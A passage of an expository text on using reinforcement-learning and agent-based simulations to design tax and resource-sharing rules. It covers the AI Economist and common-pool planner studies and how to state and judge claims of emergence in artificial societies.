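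These benchmarks are not people, however, and four humans with the same screen and instructions might also drain the reserve, as Janssen's silent groups did. Two of the three models were lightweight versions, so stronger models might plan further ahead. The obvious next step is to add a chat before each round, since messages raised the human harvest by about 40%. If language models talked as fluently as people but still drained the reserve, they would only be imitating negotiation.

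### Matching agents to questions

Some researchers avoid the validation problem by making weaker claims about their simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use language models to play companies, regulators and funders that respond to published test scores. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a predictor. They also repeat it with simple written rules in place of the language models. This version needs little enough computation to run many times, and it shows which results depend on the models' reasoning.

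That is a sensible use of language models, but the choice depends on the question. For a fishery whose users are about to face new rules, it might look like this:

| Question | Suitable agents | Evidence needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Could a territory form without anyone planning it? | Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch | None to show that it can happen; field observations to argue that it does |
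| How do rewards and geography change what is easy to learn? | Reinforcement-learning agents | The same change made in a human experiment |
| What will similar users do next season under the same rules? | Behavioural clones | Detailed records, with whole groups set aside for testing |
| How will the harvest respond to a moderate new fee? | Calibrated learning agents | Behaviour at several levels of cost |
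| What arguments and compromises might come up at a meeting? | Language-model agents | Transcripts of real meetings |
| How many users will accept the compromise? | None of these on their own | A survey or a trial with the users |

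## Designing taxes and resource rules in simulation

Economists can rarely test a new tax on a country, but they can use reinforcement learning to study how it changes behaviour in a simulated population. A social planner, a separate learning agent that sets rules for the others, tests taxes or allocations and gradually favours those that score well. A high score is useful only if people would respond to the rules roughly as the simulated population does.

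### Two levels of learning

The planner should choose the rule τ that gives the highest social welfare *W* after everyone has adjusted to it:

$$\max_{\tau}\; W\big(\tau,\, \pi^*(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\pi^*(\tau)$ is the set of policies the agents would learn if τ stayed in force and each agent maximised its own return. But during training, the planner learns only from the agents' current behaviour. Suppose a builder earns 200 coins a year and the planner raises a flat tax from 20% to 80%. The builder has not adapted yet, so revenue jumps from 40 coins to 160, and the planner learns to favour high taxes. Later the builder learns that work hardly pays and earns only 40 coins, so revenue falls to 32. If the planner then tries a low tax, that looks bad too, because the builder needs time to learn to work again.

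Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, made this process more stable by training in stages, much like those that Curry and colleagues used:

1. Agents first learn without taxes, for 25 or 50 million steps (the paper gives both figures). The labour cost of each action starts low and rises, because untrained agents would otherwise learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes start with a ceiling of 10%, which gradually rises. A strong bonus for varied choices keeps the planner's rates close to random, so the agents experience many different taxes and learn to respond to them.
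3. As this bonus shrinks, the planner begins to favour rates that raise welfare. Training with taxes lasts a billion steps in total.

The researchers also updated the agents' network ten times as often as the planner's, which helped the agents keep up with changes in the rules.

### An economy of gatherers and builders

The main world of the AI Economist has four or ten agents on a grid with wood and stone. Agents can gather these materials, trade them at auction, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the agent's building skill. Every action costs labour, and an agent with *C* coins and *L* units of accumulated labour has utility

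$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta = 0.23$$

Each additional coin is therefore worth a little less than the last. For an agent with 100 coins, ten more add about 3.4 to utility, while building a house costs 2.1 in labour. If a tax takes 60% of those ten coins, the gain falls to about 1.4 and an unskilled agent should stop building. A skilled agent that earns 30 coins per house should carry on. (This leaves out the labour of getting the materials and the agent's share of the tax revenue.)

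An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in increments of five percentage points. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income within its bracket. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents. The planner can see what agents own and earn, but not how skilled they are.

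Without taxes, the least skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build. The researchers didn't assign these occupations, but they set the differences in skill that made them profitable.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two versions of social welfare. One is the agents' average utility, weighted by the inverse of their income. The other is productivity (the total number of coins) multiplied by equality, which is scaled to be 0 when one agent has everything.

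### The Saez formula

The researchers first checked their method on a much simpler economy with a known solution. Each of 100 agents chooses once how much to work, and no agent's choice affects what is best for another. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived the best marginal tax rate at income *z* under such conditions:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

*G* is the weight the welfare objective gives to people who earn more than *z*. *a* is larger where many people earn about *z* and few earn more. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 26% with an elasticity of 0.87, but only 9% with an elasticity of 3.

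In this economy, the planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives and achieved about the same welfare. The formula's assumptions do not hold in the gather-and-build economy. Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity there at about 0.87, based on the agents' incomes under various flat taxes. But when they tried a range of values in the formula, welfare was highest at about 3.

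They attribute much of the difference to interactions between agents. A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins makes the best builder buy less wood and stone, so the two least skilled agents earn less, even though their own incomes never reach that bracket. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

### Gains over other taxes, and tax avoidance

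On a map with four connected areas, the learned taxes improved on the Saez taxes by these amounts:

| Welfare objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers gave the formula the elasticity that worked best, which makes the comparison fair to it in one respect. Both gains were smaller with ten agents, but two population sizes are too few to show what would happen with thousands. The planner also did better than no tax and a simplified US federal income tax. But in one of four additional ten-agent worlds, its advantage over the US tax, measured by equality times productivity, could have been due to chance.

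A more serious limitation is that Zheng and colleagues measured welfare in the last 3,000 episodes of training. The results therefore show how well a planner can fit a tax to an economy it has trained on for a billion steps, and a slightly different economy would be a harder test.

With four agents, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on the brackets on either side. High earners learned to pay less by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Under a simpler tax of 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins, 10% above that, and nothing below, an agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 145.2 in total. If it earns the same total but splits it into 39 coins one year and 281 the next, it pays 84.7.

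Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under the US tax, because its rates only rise with income, so uneven earnings can never reduce the total bill. They present the avoidance as a realistic strategy that the planner can handle. That is reasonable, but the rates the planner chose helped make the strategy profitable.

### People, critics and a warning

An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported that a learned tax raised equality times productivity 16% above its level under the Saez tax in simulation. It also tested a learned tax on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. With these participants, the learned tax balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez tax, although income-weighted welfare was higher. The 2021 version reports results from simulated agents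 only.

The researchers write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". The simulated world leaves out most of the opportunities and costs that real people face. They want future versions to be calibrated to real data and to produce taxes that people can understand. They also warn that someone could use a more advanced version to increase inequality, and use the AI system to hide that decision.

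The researchers are less cautious when they claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's objection that past data cannot show how people will behave once a policy changes. The simulated agents adapt to each tax, but the researchers chose the agents' preferences, skills and learning algorithm. Real taxpayers might respond in ways the simulation does not include, such as moving abroad or hiding income.

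Rawat's general criticisms of reinforcement learning apply here too: the algorithms depend on accurate simulators and can settle on poor policies without any sign that they have done so. A tax could look successful only because the agents have not yet found the best way to avoid it. Freezing the tax and retraining one agent at a time would help rule this out. According to Caftory and colleagues, later studies in the same series used simulations calibrated to data to design pandemic policies and subsidies.

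### A planner trained on imitations of people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built their simulated population from records of human play. Their 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, reports the same four experiments.

Four people share a pool that starts with 200 flowers. In each round, a manager offers each player some flowers from the pool, and the player decides how many to keep as income and how many to return. Returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool holds at most 200. If players return about 71% (1/1.4) of what they receive, the pool stays the same size. But each player would earn more in the current round by keeping everything.

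The researchers compared the learned planner with three simple rules, which calculate player *i*'s offer from the pool *R* and the players' previous returns *c*:

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The equal rule sets *w* to 1, the proportional rule sets it to 0, and the mixed rule uses 0.5. In an example from the preprint, each player receives 50 flowers and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool then contains 42 × 1.4 = 58.8 flowers, and the next offers are:

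| Player | Returned | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

The equal rule gives players no individual reason to return anything. The proportional rule gives them one, but it permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing, because a player without flowers has nothing to return in the next round.

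To create the simulated players, the researchers recorded 537 games with people, including 234 under early versions of the planner. They used behavioural cloning to train neural networks with memory on these games, with the offers, previous returns and pool size as inputs. They then trained the planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds, but not for equality.

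### Four trials with new people

The first trial had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of the three simple rules and 40 under the planner. On average, groups kept about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three simple rules. Incomes were also more equal under the planner, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The equal and mixed rules had the lowest coefficients, at about 0.1, but mainly because nobody earned much.

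The pool lasted to round 40 in 65% of games under the planner and 60% under the proportional rule. All four players were still active at the end in none of the proportional games, 5% of the equal games and 30% of the mixed ones. For the planner, the paper gives the figure as 55% "of these" games. This probably means 55% of all 40 games, which is exactly 22, because 55% of the 26 games that lasted is not a whole number. If the figure does refer to those 26, all four players stayed active in about 36% of all the planner's games, only slightly better than the mixed rule.

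Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner (described below) and ran three more trials. They report rank-sum tests, which can be converted roughly into the chance that a randomly chosen group under one rule earns more than one under another:

| Trial | Groups per rule | Comparison | Chance of earning more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Planner against proportional rule | 71% |
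| 2 | 40 | Planner against proportional rule | 69% |
| 2 | 40 | Simple rule against proportional rule | 66% |
| 3 | 80 | Retrained planner against simple rule | 61% |
| 4 | 40 | Retrained planner against proportional rule, first game | 64% |
| 4 | 40 | The same groups, third game | 89% |

In the second trial, group earnings did not differ significantly between the original planner and the simple rule, but incomes were more equal under the simple rule. For the third trial, the researchers trained new clones on 990 games and a new planner on those clones. Groups earned somewhat more under this planner than under the simple rule, but their incomes were again less equal. In the fourth trial, each group played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though its instructions explained how much players could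 keep without shrinking the pool. That trial did not include the simple rule, under which earnings might also have risen with experience.

Participants clearly preferred the simple rule to the planner. They rated the rule as fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again. The researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but had described only the planner's goal, so some of the preference may come from the explanation. Telling players how the planner typically behaves would test this.

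The trials included 4,952 people from the UK or the US, counting those whose games served as training data. Participants could not talk to each other or take flowers freely from the pool, so the planner solved a more controlled problem than fishing communities face.

### The rule in plain words

The planner shared flowers more equally when the pool was large and favoured generous players when it was small. It often stopped making offers to players who returned little. Unlike the proportional rule, which never resumes offers to players it has cut off, the planner usually resumed them after one to five rounds, with a more generous offer.

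The simple rule imitates this by letting *w* depend on the pool: $w = (R/200)^{22}$. Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets:

| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so an offer of 0.07 does not let anyone back into the game. Koster and colleagues found in simulations that forgiving players earlier gave worse results, because the offers were too small to be useful.

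Sharing a full pool can also increase the group's earnings by preventing waste. If all four players return 90% of 200 flowers, they keep only 20, and growth would bring the pool to 252, but 52 flowers are lost because the pool is limited to 200. If one player returns only 15%, the average return is about 71%, the pool stays almost full and the group keeps 57.5.

The researchers also suggest that the planner uses generous offers to encourage players to return more. They cite the finding that its offers are most strongly related to what players return in the same round. But players can't return more than they receive, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns even if generosity didn't affect anyone's willingness to cooperate. The *share* that players return after an unexpectedly generous offer would be better evidence.

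### Networks of overlapping pools

A fishing village may share one lake with its neighbours to the north and another with those to the south. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to such situations. Each of 50 simulated individuals has a pool that it shares with its neighbours in a network. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, and each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit. A planner then divides each pool among its members. An individual whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute.

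The individuals copy their neighbours' strategies rather than learning through rewards. Each compares its latest payoff with that of a random neighbour, and the probability of copying depends on the difference. If the neighbour earned 2 more, the probability is 88%.

Dividing each pool equally caused cooperation to collapse. Dividing it in proportion to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected individuals, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% over 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Its reward was the average level of resources, with no term for cooperation or equality.

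The planner needed a lot of help to learn this. In eight training runs without guidance, cooperation never exceeded 90% and averaged 5%. When the planner could imitate the equal and proportional rules early in training, the average rose to 61%. Runs succeeded only when the researchers added a version of the simple rule from Koster and colleagues, and then seven out of eight did. So the planner improved on a good rule it was given rather than discovering one from scratch.

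Oin and colleagues also approximated the planner with a table of simple rules. The rules divide pools centred on well-connected individuals more equally when resources are plentiful, divide pools centred on moderately connected individuals mostly by contribution, and sometimes let poorly connected individuals keep more of their own pool. In tests on newly generated networks over 20,000 steps, the planner's performance declined in two of the four network types, while the rules worked well in all four. The simplification may have removed details that suited only the training networks.

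The two studies reach different conclusions about how to share resources when they are scarce. Koster and colleagues' rule divides resources least equally when the pool is low. In Oin and colleagues' networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the planner gave equal sharing the most weight, about 40%, where resources were lowest, probably because individuals there need a minimum level of resources to cooperate at all. A government would need to know which situation more closely resembles its own before basing a redistribution policy on either study.

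### What each design was tested on

| Design | Population used in training | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist, 2020 | Learning agents | A trial with online participants; no clear gain in equality times productivity |
| AI Economist, 2021 | Learning agents | None |
| Common-pool planner | Clones of human players | Four trials with new groups; higher earnings than under the proportional rule in the three trials that included it |
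| Network planner | Individuals who copy successful neighbours | None |

The common-pool planner has by far the strongest evidence that its rules work on people, but its rules were also the easiest to transfer from simulation to people. Its clones imitated people playing the same game, with the same number of players and the same growth rate. Nobody can record hundreds of complete runs of a tax system under different policies. Learning agents can explore taxes that no country has tried, but it is much less certain that people would respond as the agents do.

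### Who chooses the welfare objective

In all of these studies, the researchers chose what the planner should maximise, and such a choice can contain value judgements that are hard to see. With four agents, equality times productivity equals the sum of everyone's coins, weighted 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from the poorest agent to the richest, so an extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to the total. The objective also ignores labour, so a tax that made everybody work twice as hard for 1% more coins would count as an improvement. Income-weighted utility does include labour, and it gives an agent with 10 coins seven times the weight of an agent with 70.

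Zheng and colleagues found that, with ten agents, the two objectives led to different patterns of tax rates, and that rates were lower overall when the objective was equality times productivity.

Koster and colleagues' planner maximises total earnings, however unequal they are. In the example where three players return 90% and one returns 15%, the three keep 5 flowers each and the fourth keeps 42.5. The planner's objective scores this far higher than a round in which all four return 90% and keep 5 each. Incomes under the planner were fairly equal in practice, but the objective does not guarantee that they will be.

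One alternative is to let the people who will live under a rule choose it. In an earlier study with a different game, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to win players' votes. This gives participants a say, although a majority could still vote for a rule that harms a minority. Researchers can also train planners for several objectives and publish how each would affect the poorest, the average and the richest person, so that people could debate the outcomes instead of a formula.

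### How a planner exploits errors in its population

A planner chooses the rules that score highest in the simulation, even when the simulation's errors inflate those scores. Suppose ten rules would all earn real people 100 points, but the simulation misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking rule will then appear to earn about 115 on average. With 1,000 such rules, it will appear to earn about 132, and everything above 100 is error. Zheng and colleagues describe comparing billions of economic designs as a strength of their method, but a larger search also has more chances to find such errors.

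The common-pool clones may have errors of this kind. A clone always returns an amount from the range to which it assigns the highest probability. If 60% of people in some situation would return about three-quarters of their flowers and 40% would return nothing, the clone returns about three-quarters every time. A planner could then learn to make large offers in that situation without ever getting nothing back. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that the planner can make offers unlike any in the human data, where the clones have to extrapolate. They chose the first set of clones partly for predicting people accurately and partly for earning a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a random one.

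These problems seem to have done little damage. The clones' results closely matched those of people in the first trial. The clones also correctly predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the planner, though they had not been trained on games played under it. Retraining them on games played under the planner also filled some of the gaps in the data.

A modeller who cannot run large human trials has weaker protections against errors in the clones. One is to train several sets of clones on different groups of people, use some sets to train the planner and keep the others for testing. If a rule scores 150 points with the training clones and 110 with the others, the planner has probably exploited errors in the training clones. This comparison will not reveal mistakes that all the clones share, for example because none of the recorded players experienced a long exclusion. Another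 protection is to search only among rules with one or two adjustable numbers, like the exponent in the simple rule, which leaves fewer ways to exploit an error.

The modeller can also run a small human trial in the situations where the planner's behaviour differs most from the training data, such as long games in the common-pool study. The clones predicted that games under the planner would last 271 rounds on average if allowed to continue, compared with 105 under the proportional rule, but the human games ended after about 40 rounds or fewer.

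## Stating and judging a claim of emergence

Koster and colleagues could test their planner's rules on new groups of people. Most artificial societies are never tested this way, so researchers have to argue that a pattern in the simulation explains something in real societies.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein, one of the two authors of Sugarscape, gave the best-known standard for this argument. "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," wrote Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. To grow a norm or an unequal distribution of wealth, a modeller gives many separate agents simple rules, lets them interact, and sees whether the pattern forms. If *G* stands for "grown" and *E* for "explained", the motto is

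$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex)$$

or, for every pattern *x*, if nobody has grown it, nobody has explained it. Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, still calls this the touchstone of agent-based modelling.

The motto concerns how a pattern forms. Epstein accepts that proving mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium may explain why players keep defecting, but the proof doesn't show how they came to defect. The motto also holds only if the pattern arose from many separate decisions. A historian who finds a law that assigned families to neighbourhoods by race has explained the segregation without growing it in a simulation.

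The usual objection is that growing a pattern shows only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce it. Epstein agrees, and calls rules that generate a pattern a "candidate explanation". His example of a poor candidate is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern, but not in the way a plant grows. It starts with the tip, adds a few outer branches, and then jumps to a piece of root. The objection therefore applies to people who take Epstein's motto to mean that growing a pattern is enough to explain it.

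Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, adds that the agents should be psychologically plausible and that the pattern should form on a time scale that matters to people. Both conditions are awkward for reinforcement learning. The agents in the reputation study needed the equivalent of 69 days of non-stop play. Epstein also separates what a model generates from what it assumes, since a model can't explain its own assumptions. The study of silly rules, for example, assumed the taboos on berries, so it can't explain where taboos come from.

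### The case of Long House Valley

A model of the Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, illustrates how hard it is to establish more than a candidate explanation. Its agents are households that settle, farm maize, have children and die in a reconstruction of an Arizona valley from about 800 to 1300. The simulated population rose and fell roughly when the real one did. Both populations crashed around 1300, but some simulated households remained after the real valley had emptied. Epstein suggests that institutions or culture may explain the difference.

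Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues that the model doesn't explain the history at all, because indefinitely many other rules would reproduce it about as well. He contrasts it with a simulated car crash, which relies on measured materials and well-confirmed laws of motion. Nobody can observe how these households made decisions, and an experiment with living people might not apply to settlers in an empty valley or to their descendants in a famine. He concludes that such models show how a society could work but don't provide a causal history.

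This standard rules out many ordinary explanations in history. But the demand for independent evidence about the rules is reasonable, and it is easier to meet for living people, whom researchers can observe and test.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model to test how much the households' behaviour contributed to the match. He compared it with a simpler estimate that sets the number of households each year to the number the land could feed. The behavioural rules improved the fit only modestly. Most of the fit came from two settings that adjust how many households the valley could support. In the best-fitting version, harvests were 56% of their reconstructed level.

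The same comparison would be useful for learning agents. Before attributing a pattern in the orchard to learning, a modeller could replace the trained agents with ones that always walk to the nearest apple. Any part of the pattern that remains doesn't depend on what the agents learned.

### Two models with the same inequality

When different processes lead to the same result, researchers speak of equifinality. Suppose that two models of an orchard each have four agents, and that in both the returns are 10, 10, 10 and 70, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. In the first, one agent keeps the others out of the best area with a beam. In the second there is no beam, but one agent moves faster than the others. The Gini coefficient cannot distinguish the two, but an intervention can:

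| Change | Exclusion model | Speed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Disable any beam | Falls | Stays at 0.45 |
| Give everyone the same speed | Stays at 0.45 | Falls |

The physics paper *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) describes a purer case. In its simulations, all agents start with the same amount of money. Two agents meet at random, and one of them, also chosen at random, pays the other. Nothing happens if the payer can't afford it. The payment is always 1 unit under one rule and a random fraction of the average amount of money per agent under another. Both rules lead to the same exponential distribution, in which the share of agents with more than *m* is $e^{-m/T}$, where *T* is the average amount of money per agent.

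The Gini coefficient, in the form given by Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, is the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the mean. In an exponential distribution the average gap equals the mean, so

$$G = \frac{T}{2T} = 0.5$$

All agents in this economy are equally skilled, patient and powerful. The distribution stayed the same when Drăgulescu and Yakovenko added firms that borrow, hire workers and sell products. An observer who saw only a Gini coefficient of 0.5 could not tell whether exclusion, talent or luck had produced it.

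Despite equifinality, data on the whole distribution can rule out some mechanisms. If the loser instead hands over a third of its own money, for example, the distribution has a different shape, with very few agents close to zero. Records of the same people over time can rule out more. If agents have 1,000 units on average, the first rule moves 1 unit per payment and the second moves about 500, so each agent's wealth changes far more slowly under the first, even though a snapshot would look the same.

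Epstein regards having several candidates as "an embarrassment of riches" and proposes that modellers search for them automatically. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* ran such a search on a model of alcohol use already calibrated to data, and found many alternative rules for the agents' behaviour. Recovering one correct rule from group totals is much harder. Carras (2023), in *Agent Based Model Discovery with Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-learners to reproduce summary statistics from a model of school choice, but the learners' behaviour only partly matched that of the original agents.

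### Four meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use the word "emergent" in at least four senses, and a pattern can qualify under one without qualifying under another.

In agent-based modelling, a pattern is usually called emergent if it is **not written into the rules**. Patterns produced by learning agents meet this definition too easily, because the modeller doesn't write rules for the agents' behaviour. It is more useful to ask whether the rewards, actions or map already contain the pattern.

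In one sense, behaviour is emergent if the modeller did not foresee it. Epstein responds to this sense by asking, "Surprising to whom?" Ronald and Sipper (2001) include surprise in their test for emergence but admit that people are easily surprised. They consider how hard it is for an observer who knows the design to connect it with the behaviour.

In one sense, a pattern is emergent if it is **not present in one agent alone**. Inequality qualifies, because a single agent can't be unequal. But so does the total weight of a crowd, so meeting this definition is little evidence that a pattern is interesting. Epstein also points out that a description of a single bee should include how it responds to other bees, and that a good enough description would explain the hive.

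A claim of emergence can mean that a pattern is **not deducible without running the model**. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "weak emergence" in *Weak Emergence* (1997). According to Baker's *Emergence and Simulation*, Bedau's definition requires that the pattern follow from the system's rules and outside conditions, but be derivable only by simulation. One of Bedau's examples is the Game of Life, in which a single rule decides whether each square of an infinite grid is alive or dead at the next step.

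According to an older, stronger doctrine, emergent properties cannot be deduced even in principle. Epstein shows that no computer simulation can support this doctrine, because every run is a deduction from the program and its inputs, including the random seed.

These examples show how the four senses come apart:

| Pattern | Not written in | Not foreseen | Not in one agent | Needs simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
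| Exponential distribution of money | Yes | No, physicists expected it | Yes | No, a short proof gives it |
| Guarding a region of the orchard | Yes | Reported as a discovery in 2017, expected by 2021 | Yes | As far as anyone knows |
| Segregation when the reward penalises unlike neighbours | Barely | No | Yes | Only for the exact map |
| A row without apples, caused by a bug | No | Yes | No | No |

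A paper that calls a result emergent should say which sense of the word it means. Readers can check a specific claim, such as "We did not reward agents for guarding entrances."

### What a label requires

The name given to a behaviour can suggest a conclusion that the experiment doesn't support. The beam in the orchard protected apples by removing harvesters, but if researchers call it "punishment", readers may conclude that punishment protects shared resources. Fines, which are much closer to what people mean by punishment, did not help ordinary selfish agents or people who couldn't talk to each other.

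A modeller can check a label by writing down what it requires and comparing this with what the agents do:

| Label | What it requires | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, in the orchard | A response to something the target did | Removed rivals, which all looked alike, without remembering what they had done |
| Punishment, with taboo berries | The same | Hit agents that the program had marked as offenders, for a reward |
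| Discrimination, in the boat race | Treating partners differently by group when their behaviour gives no reason to | Chose by colour among bots whose colour no longer predicted how they rowed |
| Property, in the orchard | Others respect a claim, at least to some extent, without constant force | Kept others out with a beam that only one agent had |

"Punishment" is wrong for the orchard but acceptable for the taboo, as long as the paper explains that the program identified the offenders. "Discrimination" fits the choices in the boat race, though it doesn't imply that the learners disliked anyone. "Colour preference" would have been the safer term before the tests with uninformative colours. "Defended area" is more accurate than "property" for the last row.

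Readers also add labels to a model's rules. Schelling's tokens stayed in place when half of their neighbours were of the other kind, so his rule doesn't require dislike of the other group. Larooij and Törnberg interpret it that way when they complain that the model seemed to trace segregation to an innate dislike, leaving out structural racism and redlining (denying loans to certain neighbourhoods).

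### A ladder of claims

Claims about a simulated society range from modest to ambitious, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Typical wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | "Agents can learn to…" | One well-documented run in which the reward and actions don't already amount to the pattern |
| Sufficient in this model | "In this model, X leads to…" | A change to X alone, with controls and enough seeds |
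| Robust across models | "Several kinds of learner…" | Other algorithms, settings and maps, and a version built by someone else |
| Matches people | "People respond in the same way…" | The same change made with people, and a comparison of the size and course of the effect |
| Predicts | "New groups will…" | A model fixed in advance and data that played no part in building it |

A claim at the third level needs sensitivity tests like those in the pricing debate. The fourth level covers several degrees of resemblance to people. The order of the levels is only approximate. A behavioural clone may predict next season's harvest without explaining it, and Epstein notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will happen.

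The claim that X *is* the cause of a pattern in a particular society goes beyond all five claims. It also requires evidence that X was present there and that rival mechanisms fit the facts less well.

### Auditing one sentence

"Inequality rises where exclusion is easier" is a natural summary of Perolat and colleagues' experiment with walls and entrances. The experiment supports this as a claim about what is possible, since returns were less equal where regions had a single entrance.

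Even within this model, the claim that easier exclusion is sufficient has only partial support, because the walls also slowed movement and the researchers did not test the walls without the beam.

The sentence also leaves out a condition. Suppose that *k* of *n* agents each hold one region, that these regions yield equally, and that everyone else gets nothing. The Gini coefficient is then

$$G = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

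With twelve agents, it is 0.67 if there are four regions and 0 if there are twelve, however easily each agent can keep the others out. Easy exclusion could even reduce inequality if it let slow agents protect a patch from fast ones. So the sentence applies, at best, where there are fewer defensible places than agents. A modeller could test this by building maps with four, eight and twelve regions and the same total number of apples.

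There is little evidence from other models. Guo and colleagues' selfish agents stripped the apples whether or not the map had rooms they could defend, but average returns don't show how equally the agents shared the apples. The human evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because Janssen's large experiment varied messages and fines, not how easily people could keep others out. Nobody has used the orchard to predict inequality in a new group of people, so the claim can't reach the last level yet.

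The evidence supports a longer sentence instead: "Among twelve deep Q-learners in an orchard with four walled regions, returns were less equal when each region had one entrance than when it had three, possibly because single entrances are easier to guard." This version specifies the learners and the comparison, and marks the explanation as uncertain.

### What a report must contain

Readers can do such an audit only if the report gives them enough detail. Many researchers describe agent-based models with the ODD protocol, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and 27 colleagues published in 2006. The letters stand for overview, design concepts and details. Its fixed order makes omissions easier to spot, but a model with learning agents needs some additions:

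| Part of ODD | What it covers | What to add for learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Purpose, agents, scales and the order of events | What one step represents; whether agents act at the same time; how training differs from testing |
| Design concepts | What the modeller imposes and what emerges, what agents sense, what is random | The exact observations; every term in the reward; whether agents share a network |
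| Details | Starting conditions, input data and the rules for each process | The algorithm, network, learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule; the length of training and the rule for stopping |

Gaur and colleagues cite earlier findings that most publications on reinforcement learning leave out some hyperparameters or implementation details, and that many lack significance tests. Even a full table of settings doesn't help if it contradicts the text, as with the two beam lengths in the orchard.

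The report should also show every run used for the main claim. If the researchers excluded a run, they should explain why and say whether they had set the exclusion rule beforehand. For a model that aims to reproduce a real history, Epstein recommends running many simulated histories with different seeds and checking where the true one falls among them. Rules whose typical run resembles the true history explain more than rules that reach it only in a rare run, and readers can't tell the two apart from a picture of the best run.

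Failed variants belong in the report too. Johanson and colleagues reported that trade almost vanished without the hunger penalty, which told readers more about the causes of trade than another successful run would have. A short table could list each variant, the number of seeds, and the result, including variants the researchers abandoned before the main experiment.

Finally, along with the code and seeds, researchers should publish the script that produces each figure and the versions of any software the code depends on. Larooij and Törnberg write that attempts to replicate agent-based models have almost always failed, and that some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

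Code can also settle what a description leaves uncertain. According to *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, the published description of the valley model has each person eat 13.33 kg of maize a month, while the program works in whole years. Both come to 160 kg a year. Janssen followed the code, in which a household could run out of food only at the end of the year, whereas under the monthly description it could run out in March.
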